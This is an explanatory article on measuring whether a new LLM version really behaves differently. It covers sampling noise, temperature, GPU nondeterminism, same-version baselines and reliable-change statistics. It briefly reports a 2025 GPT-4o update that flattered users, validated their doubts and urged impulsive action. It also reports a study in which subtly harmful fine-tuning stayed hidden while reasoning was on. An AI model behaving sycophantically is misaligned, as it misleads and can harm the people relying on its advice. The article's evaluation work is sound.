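# Telling a change between AI model versions from sampling noise and prompt sensitivity

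## What is being compared when two versions of a model are compared?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that a company sets by training the program on a great deal of text and then adjusts in a second stage called fine-tuning. Companies replace their models often, sometimes without changing the name. A version is a release with its own fixed weights. People who build software on a model, do research with it or talk to it every day have good reasons to ask whether a new version behaves differently from the old one. This is hard to tell because a model's answers also vary when its weights haven't changed. The same question asked twice may get different answers, and rewording it may change the answer more. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, recounts an experiment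 in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had shown.

The best-known attempt to measure a change between versions is *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. It reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones (numbers that have divisors besides 1 and themselves) had fallen from 84% to 51%. Journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. The answer depends on which of many possible things one compares.

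### One prompt, many possible answers

Given a prompt, the text that a user sends, a model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then repeats the process with that token added. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the probabilities of all possible answers make up the response distribution. This can be written P(y | v, x, s, c), the probability that version v gives answer y to prompt x under system message s (standing instructions that the model receives before the prompt) and settings c. A run is one answer drawn from this distribution, so one run from each of two versions is very weak evidence that their distributions differ.

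Temperature is the setting that matters most here. The software divides every score z by the temperature T before it converts scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Neo4j, a database company, gives an example with three candidate words. At a temperature of 1, "spaceman" has a probability of 66.5%, "toy" 24.5% and "friend" 9.0%. At 0.5 the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and at 2 they are 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. The order stays the same, but "friend" appears about twelve times as often at 2 as at 0.5. If someone ran the old version of a model at one of these two temperatures and the new version at the other, the outputs would differ greatly even if the two versions had identical weights.

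Chen and his co-authors used a temperature of 0.1 in their prime-number test. A low temperature makes answers steadier from run to run, but it can also make a modest shift in a model's scores for possible answers look like a total reversal. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model can only answer "prime" or "composite", and that "prime" scores half a point higher. The model then answers "prime" 62% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99.3% of the time at 0.1. If fine-tuning shifts the scores so that "composite" is half a point ahead, those shares fall to 38% and 0.7%.

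The random draws start from a seed, a number that fixes the sequence a random number generator produces. The same seed and settings should produce the same answer, but OpenAI's *Advanced usage* offers only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs. Microsoft, which also serves OpenAI's models, warns that answers can still vary when the seed and the reported server state are the same. Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers, according to the programming site Real Python.

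### What can change along with the weights

To identify a version of a model, a report has to name a snapshot, not just "GPT-4". A snapshot is a release that the provider undertakes not to change, so that, in the words of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, "performance and behavior remain consistent". An alias is a name that the provider can move from one snapshot to another. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the alias chat-latest moved to a new snapshot on August 6, 2026, and OpenAI moved it again on October 7. Someone who put the same questions to chat-latest in July and in November was therefore questioning different models. The form of a name doesn't show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Under Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the naming rules for its Claude models, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a fixed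 snapshot. Chen, Zaharia and Zou at least avoided the problem of changing aliases by using dated snapshots.

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not, because other software sits between the user and the model. Anthropic lists the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers that screen them and the logic that samples tokens. It advises customers who notice a stable model behaving differently to suspect an update to this software first. OpenAI attaches a code called the system fingerprint to its answers. The code changes when OpenAI reconfigures its servers, which it expects to do perhaps a few times a year.

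Default settings also change, and sometimes researchers cannot hold them constant. Real Python reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature except 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6, so a researcher who tested an older Claude at 0.1 cannot repeat the test on those models. Intermediaries can also change how a request is handled. For requests to Claude 4.6 or newer, OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, used to ignore one of its settings for how much a model should reason before answering. It began passing the setting on on June 22, 2026. From that day, requests from a script that already included the setting would have been handled differently, even though the model's weights were the same.

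Many current models can write out a chain of reasoning before answering, and users can often switch this off, which can change the result of a comparison. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, making a growing share of the advice subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share passed three quarters. With reasoning off, answers from the same weights shifted steadily as the share grew. Two evaluators testing the same pair of versions, one in each mode, could therefore have reached opposite conclusions without either making a calculation error.

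To attribute a difference to the version, an evaluator has to hold x, s and c constant and change only v. But a user of ChatGPT gets the weights, OpenAI's system message and the serving software as one bundle, and may only care whether the bundle has changed. If an evaluator compares bundles instead, any difference can be attributed only to the bundle as a whole.

### Three questions behind one percentage

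"Has the model changed?" can mean three things, which people easily confuse. It can mean that the response distributions of versions A and B differ for a given prompt x. It can mean that the expected score of an answer, averaged over a population of prompts, differs between the two versions. Or it can mean that the change is large enough to matter to somebody.

Fortune (2023), in its news report on the study, presented an average over many prompts as if it came from running one prompt many times. It reported that GPT-4 identified 17077 as prime "97.6% of the times it was asked" in March and 2.4% of the times in June. The first release of the study had actually given the model 500 different primes, and 97.6% was the share it labelled correctly. That share, 488 out of 500, fits a model that always gets the same 488 numbers right and the other 12 wrong, but it fits equally well a model with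 a 97.6% chance of being right on each number. The averages therefore don't show how reliably either version would classify 17077.

An average also depends on the population of prompts it is taken over, and this was a serious problem for the study. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. They tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers. March GPT-4 almost always answered that the number was prime, and June GPT-4 almost always answered that it was composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. In the transcripts they examined, the models rarely did any division. A typical March answer correctly listed all the candidate divisors, then said that none of them worked without testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor judged all four versions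 equally awful at the task.

The 84% and 51% come from a revised study, in which Chen and his co-authors used 1,000 numbers, half of them composite. If the results on the primes stayed at 97.6% and 2.4%, March GPT-4 must have been right on about 70% of the composites to average 84.0%, and June GPT-4 on nearly all of them to average 51.1%. Between the same two versions, then, average accuracy fell by 95 points on primes and by 33 on an even mixture, but rose by about 29 on composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a divisor below 30, to rule out shortcuts like checking the last digit, and the revised study had not. This may be why March GPT-4 did so much better on the revised study's composites than on theirs.

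### How much of a difference could be chance?

An average over a limited number of answers would differ a little with other prompts or other runs. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured average and the one that unlimited measurement would give. For a share p out of n independent answers, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 numbers, that is 1.2 percentage points for March GPT-4's 84.0% and 1.6 points for June's 51.1%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.0 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to two above it, and intervals built this way contain the true value about 95% of the time. Here the drop is 33 points, with an interval from 29 to 37.

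A null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, usually that there is no difference. The test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as big as the observed one if that assumption were true. Chance would effectively never produce a gap of nearly 17 standard errors, so it does not explain the gap on the prime-number questions. Whether GPT-4 got worse at mathematics is a separate question, which cannot be settled by calculating standard errors.

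Chance is harder to dismiss for another result in the same study. On 50 programming exercises, GPT-4's share of correct programs rose from 52% to 70% once the researchers had stripped out surrounding text. The confidence interval around that 18-point gain extends 19 points in either direction, so it includes zero. Comparing the two versions exercise by exercise could narrow the interval, because both faced the same problems. Kaplan credits a 2024 paper by Miller with explaining why such paired comparisons have more statistical power.

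Chen and his co-authors also checked more directly for chance differences, using an opinion survey of 1,506 questions. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June. When they ran the March version twice, its answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions, and the June version's differed on 7.0%. These two figures are a same-version baseline, the amount of difference to expect when the version has not changed, and 27% is well above both. This comparison is probably the soundest evidence in the study, but it got far less attention than the prime-number results.

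A small change in a model's average score can accompany a larger change in its individual answers. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's score fell about 4 points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed because the June version corrected some of the earlier version's mistakes and made new ones. Cacioli (2026) notes in *Beyond the Mean* that a 2-point gain could come from a slight improvement everywhere, a big improvement on a few questions, or gains and losses that nearly cancel.

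### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Whether a difference matters depends on what someone is using the model for. In the programming exercises, as first scored, GPT-4's share of directly runnable answers fell from 52% to 10%, mainly, it seems, because the June version put three quotation marks before and after its code. Chat windows need these marks to display code neatly, but they stop the program from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the scoring counted an attempt to be helpful against the model and never checked whether the code was correct. The 70% for cleaned-up answers, added in the revision, supports them. Yet the prompt had specified "the code only", and a company whose software fed GPT-4's answers straight into a Python interpreter would have had a broken product in June, while a person copying code out of a chat window would have had no problem. The smallest meaningful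 difference, which is the least change that would matter for a given purpose, therefore won't be the same for these two users, and it needs to be set before looking at the data.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. Capabilities come mostly from the long and expensive first stage of training, which a company never repeats for the same model. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it can bring out a capability or suppress it. On this view, the study showed that the model's behaviour had changed, but not that the model had lost any ability.

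Chen and colleagues' experiment with "happy" numbers is a clearer example than the one with primes. They asked GPT-4 to count happy numbers, those that eventually reach 1 when one keeps replacing a number by the sum of its squared digits. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that request, it rose from 27.0% to 32.0%. Whether GPT-4 had become worse at the task therefore depended on the prompt. The benefit of asking for steps had nearly vanished, which the researchers attributed to June GPT-4 following instructions less well. There is some evidence for that explanation, though part of it also rests on strict scoring. On one test, which asked for a yes or no in square brackets, compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because the June version wrote the answer with a capital letter.

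Narayanan and Kapoor's reply showed only that the evidence for a loss of ability was bad, and they were careful not to claim that GPT-4 had kept every ability it had in March. Zou says in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor listed prompt sensitivity first among the hard problems of evaluation, asking whether one is measuring something intrinsic to the model or an artifact of the prompt.

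### Why character matters

Some of the largest shifts in the 2023 study were changes in character, meaning a model's tendencies in tone, manner, values and conduct, and had little to do with ability. GPT-4 answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, and its refusals shrank from a paragraph of explanation to a single sentence. It gave an opinion on 97.6% of the survey questions in March and 22.1% in June.

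A change of this kind led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Some relied on it for deeply personal advice.

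OpenAI compared the new version with the old one before release. The new version generally did well on standard test sets, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, and the company relied on the test and trial results. The user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy. OpenAI concedes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so a more flattering model could be expected to score well. After withdrawing the new version, the company promised to treat personality problems as a possible reason to block a launch, even when it cannot measure them perfectly.

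OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday it rewrote ChatGPT's system message to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Someone who tested ChatGPT on Saturday and again in the first hours of Monday could have found a real change in its behavior even though the weights were the same.

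## How much does an unchanged model differ from itself when asked again?

When a model version gets the same prompt twice at an ordinary temperature, its two answers usually begin alike and then diverge. Each randomly drawn token affects all the later ones, so one different word early on can lead to a different example or conclusion. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated prompts to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, at a temperature of 0.7, and nearly every run produced new wording.

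Most changes in an answer's wording don't affect a comparison of versions, which depends on how much the score moves. Suppose someone rates answers for flattery from 1 to 5, and one version's ratings on a prompt have a standard deviation (the typical distance of a rating from the average) of 0.8. The gap between two single runs of that version then has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √2, or about 1.1 points, even though the model hasn't changed. An evaluator who ran each of two versions once and saw flattery rise by a point would have almost no evidence that the versions differ.

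### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest score instead of drawing at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test of this on a large open model, Qwen3-235B. The researchers sent it "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

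The differences start with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the sum. If a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding a second 4 again has no effect. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A model's score for a token depends on many long sums, and the software commonly computes them in BF16, a 16-bit format that stores 1.00012 as 1.

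The order of addition can change between two identical requests because the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together, varies. A large batch can give every core of the graphics chip (GPU) whole sums to compute, but with a small one some cores would stand idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts afterwards, which changes the order. Users can't see how many other people are sending requests, so the result looks random to them. Another popular explanation is that the cores finish at unpredictable moments and the chip adds up their results as they arrive. Thinking Machines Lab considers this incomplete, because its researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. When they substituted routines that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 of the model's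 answers were identical.

This made a test job that normally took 26 seconds take 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, built on the same routines. These still give different results on different types of chip, a problem that *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) aims to fix. People who run a model on their own machines can therefore remove this noise, but customers of a provider depend on the provider to do it.

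Rounding errors are tiny and alter an answer only where two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one hardware set-up, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They ran four small open models at temperature zero on twelve set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by what their abstract calls "up to 9%". That figure is a standard deviation, 9.15 percentage points, which means the highest and lowest of the twelve scores were at least 17.5 points apart.

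It is also the most extreme figure in the study. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and long chains of reasoning contain many near-ties. The same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points on a test of 500 problems, and the two models without reasoning stayed below 2 points on both tests. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers. Yuan and colleagues attributed the changing order of sums to the scheduling of parallel work, an explanation that Thinking Machines Lab disputes. Their measurements are valid whichever explanation is correct, because they deliberately varied batch size and hardware.

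### What temperature zero hides

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's answers nearly constant, but it also hides how close the model was to answering differently. Suppose a user describes a reckless plan and asks for a one-word verdict, and at temperature 1 the old version answers "yes" 5% of the time and the new version 40% of the time. At temperature zero, both versions always answer "no".

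Setting the temperature to zero does not make a test more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines true-or-false questions on which a model's chances of being right range evenly from 0 to 1. At a temperature of 1, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences in difficulty between questions and 1/6 from random sampling. At temperature zero, the model is right every time on questions where its chance was above one half and wrong every time on the rest. Sampling then adds no variance, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged. Repeated runs could have averaged away the 1/6 at temperature 1, but they cannot reduce the 1/4 at temperature zero. The average score can also change. If the chances range evenly from 1/3 to 1, it rises from 67% to 75% with no change in the weights.

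*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) reports a similar trade-off in real data. It compared models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures, but most of it came from the choice of questions at 0.2 and from the random sampling of answers at 0.8.

It is usually better to keep the temperature that users get and average over many runs. Averaging also reduces the effect of hardware noise. When Yuan and colleagues averaged 64 runs per problem at a temperature of 0.7, the accuracy of their 7-billion-weight model had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points across six set-ups.

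### Comparing a version with itself

An evaluator can estimate how much difference to expect when nothing has changed by comparing a version with itself. Suppose the plan is to compare 10 runs of version A with 10 runs of version B on every prompt. The evaluator collects 20 runs of A per prompt, splits them at random into two sets of 10, and compares the sets using the same prompts, settings, scoring and formula planned for A and B. The result is the same-version baseline, and a difference between A and B has to exceed it to count as evidence of a change. A single split may give an unusually small or large difference, so it is better to repeat the split many times and check whether the difference between A and B exceeds, say, 95% of the results. Version B also needs a baseline because it may be noisier than A. In the 2023 study of ChatGPT, repeated answers from the June version of GPT-3.5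 disagreed with each other more than twice as often as those from the March version.

The sets used to measure the floor have to be the same size as the sets used to compare versions. Many measures of difference ignore direction, so their average is above zero even when the model hasn't changed, and it is higher for smaller sets. If single scores roughly follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the averages of two sets of n runs from the same version will differ by about 1.13σ/√n on average. For the flattery ratings, where σ was 0.8, this is 0.29 points for sets of 10 and 0.40 for sets of 5. An evaluator who had only 10 runs of A and split them into two sets of 5 would therefore set the floor too high for comparing sets of 10.

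If a provider runs the model, its outputs can also vary from day to day. When an evaluator queries A on Monday and B on Thursday, a baseline computed by comparing random halves of Monday's runs misses this variation and is too low. The evaluator can avoid this by querying A on both days or, better, by alternating requests to A and B over the same several days.

Bugs in the systems that serve a model can make this variation large. In August and early September 2025, three such bugs degraded the answers of several Claude models. InfoQ (2025) reports that one of them, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour of August 31, while another corrupted the output of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 on August 25–28. The symptoms and their frequency depended on which type of hardware handled the request. A baseline measured on a single unaffected afternoon earlier in August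 would not have shown this variation.

There is weaker evidence for regular cycles. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. They attribute about 20% of the variance in the ten-run averages to daily and weekly rhythms, perhaps because providers economise when their servers are busy. (Anthropic, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, denies ever reducing quality because of demand or time of day.)

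By their own numbers, such rhythms can explain little of the variation. Single answers, which they scored from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.260, so chance alone would give averages of ten answers a variance of 0.260²/10, or 0.0068. The six cycles they found have a combined variance of 0.0014, which they report as 20.3% of the total, so the total is 0.0069. Chance therefore accounts for nearly all of it. They also tested some 88 frequencies at the 5% level, which should produce about four false cycles. Still, their advice to spread runs evenly over a full week is easy to follow, and bugs like Anthropic's are reason enough to do so.

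However, a wider baseline can make real changes harder to detect. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a provider is really running the model it advertises. A trusted copy of the model repeats the work with the same random seed, and the test measures how far the provider's tokens differ from the copy's. To learn how much difference is acceptable, the researchers pooled results from several permitted hardware set-ups. With one Qwen model, differences between two types of GPU widened this baseline so much that the test struggled to detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. It did well when the provider and the copy used the same type of GPU. A baseline should therefore include only the conditions that vary between the runs of A and the runs of B.

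Comparing two halves of the same model's answers can't reveal prompt effects, because both halves answer the same prompts under the same system message and the wording influences them equally. A difference between versions can therefore be far above the baseline and still appear only when the prompts are worded a particular way.

### A worked case: personality scores with and without an event

In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model playing a character changes personality after an event like a divorce or a promotion. They studied a change of context, but subtracting the variation between repeated runs works the same way for a change of version. A system message gave the model one of 100 invented personas, and the model filled in a 44-item questionnaire that scores five traits from 1 to 5. The model then read a message announcing the event, wrote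 a reflection in reply, and filled in the questionnaire again. GPT-5.5's trait scores moved up or down by an average of 0.100 points.

For the baseline, the model filled in the questionnaire in two separate conversations with no event. Its scores changed by 0.064 between them, even though the researchers had set the temperature to zero for the questionnaires. Subtracting this baseline from the change measured with an event, persona by persona, leaves 0.036 (95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.047). Almost two thirds of the change measured with an event would therefore have appeared without one.

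Subtracting the retest noise can also reverse a ranking. Grok 4.3 seemed to react more strongly than Mistral Large 3, with a change of 0.144 against 0.134. But Grok's scores were almost twice as noisy on the retest, so its excess over that noise was smaller, at 0.065 against 0.092.

The interval for GPT-5.5 is good evidence that its scores moved by more than noise, but 0.036 probably understates how far they moved. Noise sometimes pushes a score in the opposite direction from the event, so the average absolute changes don't add. If the noise and the real shifts both followed bell curves centred on zero, the squares of their average sizes would add, and the average real shift would be √(0.100² − 0.064²), or 0.077. This figure is rough because the scores move in steps of 0.1 or more, but it is about twice the reported excess. Averaging signed changes would avoid the problem, but real shifts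 in opposite directions could then cancel out.

The two conditions also differed in ways other than the event. In the retest, no other text came before the questionnaire, so some of the excess may be due to having any earlier message. Replacing the event with a remark about the weather would have controlled for that. The model also wrote its reflection at a temperature of 0.7, which added randomness that the retest lacked. That randomness can't be the main explanation, though, because the announcement alone, with no reflection, moved GPT-5.5's scores by 0.123.

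### What more runs can and cannot fix

On a single prompt, the standard error of an average over K runs is σ/√K. For the flattery ratings, it is 0.4 points with 4 runs, 0.2 with 16 and 0.1 with 64, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. The standard error of a difference between two equally noisy versions is √2 times as large.

With many prompts there is a limit to what runs can do. Miller's analysis gives

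standard error = √((V + S/K)/n)

where n is the number of prompts, V is the variance between the prompts' expected scores and S is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. More runs shrink only S/K. In his true-or-false example, V is 1/12 and S is 1/6, which for 100 questions gives:

| Runs per question | Answers in total | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.0 |
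| 2 | 200 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 400 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 600 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.9 |

Asking 400 different questions once each would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points, which is lower than any number of runs on the original 100 could achieve. Counting repeated runs as new questions understates the standard error. Ten runs on each of 100 questions have a standard error of 3.2 points, but treating them as 1,000 independent answers would give 1.6.

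Repeated runs help more when two versions answer the same questions and are compared question by question. V then stands for the variance in the gap between the versions, which tends to be small because much the same questions are hard for both. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Sida Wang estimates that two models must differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the evaluator runs each problem once and ignores this pairing. Pairing lowers the threshold to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. The data come entirely from tests with right and wrong answers, so the gain for measures of character could differ.

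A company that cares only about its own fixed list of prompts can ignore V and make its estimate as precise as it wants by adding runs. Anyone who wants to generalise needs more prompts, and more days if a provider runs the model, because a thousand runs from one afternoon all depend on that afternoon's servers. Only a design that varies all these sources can show how much each contributes. More runs don't average out scoring mistakes either. The 2023 study first counted GPT-4's programs as failures because of the quotation marks around them, and would have made the same mistake with a hundred runs per exercise.

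## Can repeated runs show which answers changed between versions?

An average over many questions can be precise without showing which answers changed. A company whose software depends on a few dozen prompts may care more about those prompts than about the average. Engineers call it a negative flip when the old version gets a question right and the new one gets it wrong, and a positive flip when the reverse happens. Definitions of the negative flip rate vary. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image recognition, divides the number of negative flips by the total number of questions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of questions the old version got right. If the old version gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and the new one gets 50 of those wrong, the rate is 5% by the first definition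 and 10% by the second.

Sheng and Lu run each version only once per question. If two versions each have a 50% chance of getting a question right, one run of each will produce a negative flip a quarter of the time and a positive flip a quarter of the time, even though nothing has changed. Setting the temperature to zero, as Sheng and Lu do, makes the number of flips nearly repeatable, but it can exaggerate small shifts in a version's chance of answering correctly and hide large ones.

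### Reliability, from people to runs

Psychologists have a similar problem when a patient's questionnaire score improves after therapy, because the score might have changed anyway. They start from the questionnaire's reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than error. To estimate test-retest reliability, they give the same people the same questionnaire twice and correlate the two sets of scores. For the Big Five Inventory-2, a widely used personality questionnaire, Lin cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks.

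In those eight weeks people's moods change, they forget some of their first answers, and a few may really become more outgoing. A model starts each run with no memory of the last one. *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore planned a two-week gap for its human subjects and none for the models, which filled in the questionnaire several times. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025), retesting a model measures the variation in its responses to a given input, and has little to do with the stability of a trait over time.

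Split-half reliability needs only one batch of data. Psychologists usually split the items of a questionnaire into two halves, but an evaluator can split runs instead. With ten runs per question, the evaluator puts five in each half, computes every question's share of right answers in each half, and correlates the two columns of numbers. Five runs are noisier than ten, so the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts the correlation h between the halves to estimate the reliability r of the full set:

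r = 2h / (1 + h)

A correlation of 0.90 between halves becomes a reliability of 0.95. A same-version baseline uses the same kind of split but measures the difference between the halves instead of their correlation. The correlation is high whenever the questions differ greatly in difficulty, even if the answers to some of them are close to coin tosses.

### The Reliable Change Index

Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, use reliability to judge whether an individual patient has changed. The standard error of measurement is the typical error in one score:

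SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

where SD is the standard deviation of scores across people. In their example SD is 7.5 and r is 0.80, so the SEM is 3.35. The standard error of the difference between two scores is √2 times as large, or 4.74. The Reliable Change Index is the change divided by that number. A patient who rises from 32.5 to 47.5 has an index of 15/4.74, or 3.16. Without a real change, the index would fall outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time, so Jacobson and Truax conclude that this patient has changed. (The original formula of 1984 lacked the √2, according to the *Reliable change criterion calculator*, an online tool. That omission would have raised the 5% to about 17%.)

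A reliable change can still be too small to matter. The patient's score of 47.5 is closer to the patients' average of 40 than to the healthy average of 60, so this person has improved but not recovered by the criterion that Jacobson and Truax consider least arbitrary. An evaluator comparing versions likewise has to check whether a reliable change is at least as large as the smallest meaningful difference.

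### Two thousand questions, ten runs each

Cacioli applied the index to language models, with questions in place of patients. He used 2,000 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. He compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all small models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Each version answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for 80,000 answers in all.

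Average accuracy rose modestly, by 1.6 points to 38.6% for Llama and by 2.8 points to 47.7% for Qwen. But 21% of the questions changed reliably between the Llama versions and 28% between the Qwen versions, which Cacioli calls churn. For Llama, 11.0% of questions improved and 10.3% deteriorated, compared with 15.3% and 12.7% for Qwen. Most of the other questions could not show any change, because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. Llama 3.1 did worse than the earlier version in physics, and Qwen 3 did worse in law, although both improved overall.

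Cacioli also checked what a single run at temperature zero would have shown for the Llama pair. It missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that the index classed as changed. It flagged 329 questions as changed, but the index classed 83 of those as unchanged. So 25% of the flags were false, and about 5% of the roughly 1,570 unchanged questions were flagged. Cacioli mistakenly describes the 25% as the share of unchanged items that were flagged. These percentages assume that the index is right.

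### One error term for every question

Cacioli uses the index with a single standard error for all 2,000 questions, which is a serious weakness. For the Llama pair, the standard error is 0.085, so a question counts as changed if its share of right answers moves by more than 1.96 × 0.085, or 0.167. Shares out of ten move in steps of 0.1, so a difference of two right answers is enough.

Suppose that both versions get a question right half the time, and let X and Y be their numbers of right answers in ten runs each. Right and wrong are equally likely, so X + (10 − Y) behaves like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin. X and Y differ by less than two only if that number is 9, 10 or 11:

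P(|X − Y| ≤ 1) = (167,960 + 184,756 + 167,960) / 2²⁰ = 0.497

The unchanged question therefore crosses the threshold 50% of the time, when the index is supposed to make this mistake 5% of the time. The rate depends heavily on how often the versions get the question right:

| Chance of a right answer, both versions | True standard error of the difference | Differ by 2 or more | Differ by 3 or more |
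|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.224 | 50% | 26% |
| 80% | 0.179 | 39% | 16% |
| 90% | 0.134 | 24% | 6% |
| 99% | 0.044 | 0.8% | 0.02% |

The true standard error is √(2p(1 − p)/10), where p is the chance of a right answer. The figure of 0.085 is too low for questions of medium difficulty because it is a kind of average, and the many questions that a version always gets right or always gets wrong lower it. Those questions also widen the spread of difficulty, which is why the reliabilities look so high, at 0.966 to 0.996. For a question with a 50% chance of a right answer, the threshold should be 0.44, which means a difference of five answers out of ten.

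The table has a column for three answers because Cacioli gives two different counts for Llama. The 21% corresponds to 426 questions, but the 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations he lists add up to 591, or 30%. The threshold probably explains the difference. Recomputing it from his accuracy and reliability figures for all 2,000 questions gives about 0.21, which means a question has to move by three answers to count. The published threshold of 0.167 would fit the narrower spread of scores among the questions left after he removed those that couldn't show change.

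Most of the changes are nevertheless real. For Llama 3.1, the noisier of the two Llama versions, Cacioli's figures imply that p(1 − p) averages 0.063 across the questions. The chance that an unchanged question moves by three or more answers is never much above 1.05 × p(1 − p), so comparing Llama 3.1 with itself should produce at most about 130 false alarms, compared with the 426 changes found. Under the two-answer rule, the maximum is about 340 false alarms, compared with 591 changes found. For Qwen 2.5, it is about 140, compared with 560. The sizes of the changes are further evidence, since at least half of Qwen's changed questions moved by nine or ten answers out of ten, and an unchanged question with p = 0.5 would move that far only about four times in 100,000. The index is much better evidence that many answers changed than that the answer to any particular question did, especially if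 that question moved by only two or three answers.

### What the study's own checks can establish

To address the objection about unequal noise, Cacioli repeated the analysis with separate standard errors for questions of different difficulty. He reports, without giving figures, that this found even more instances of reliable change, and concludes that the single standard error is conservative. That may be true of the total, but separate standard errors lower the threshold for very easy and very hard questions and raise it for those of middling difficulty. New detections at the extremes could outnumber the false alarms removed from the middle, so a higher total does not rule out false alarms among the middling questions when a single standard error is used.

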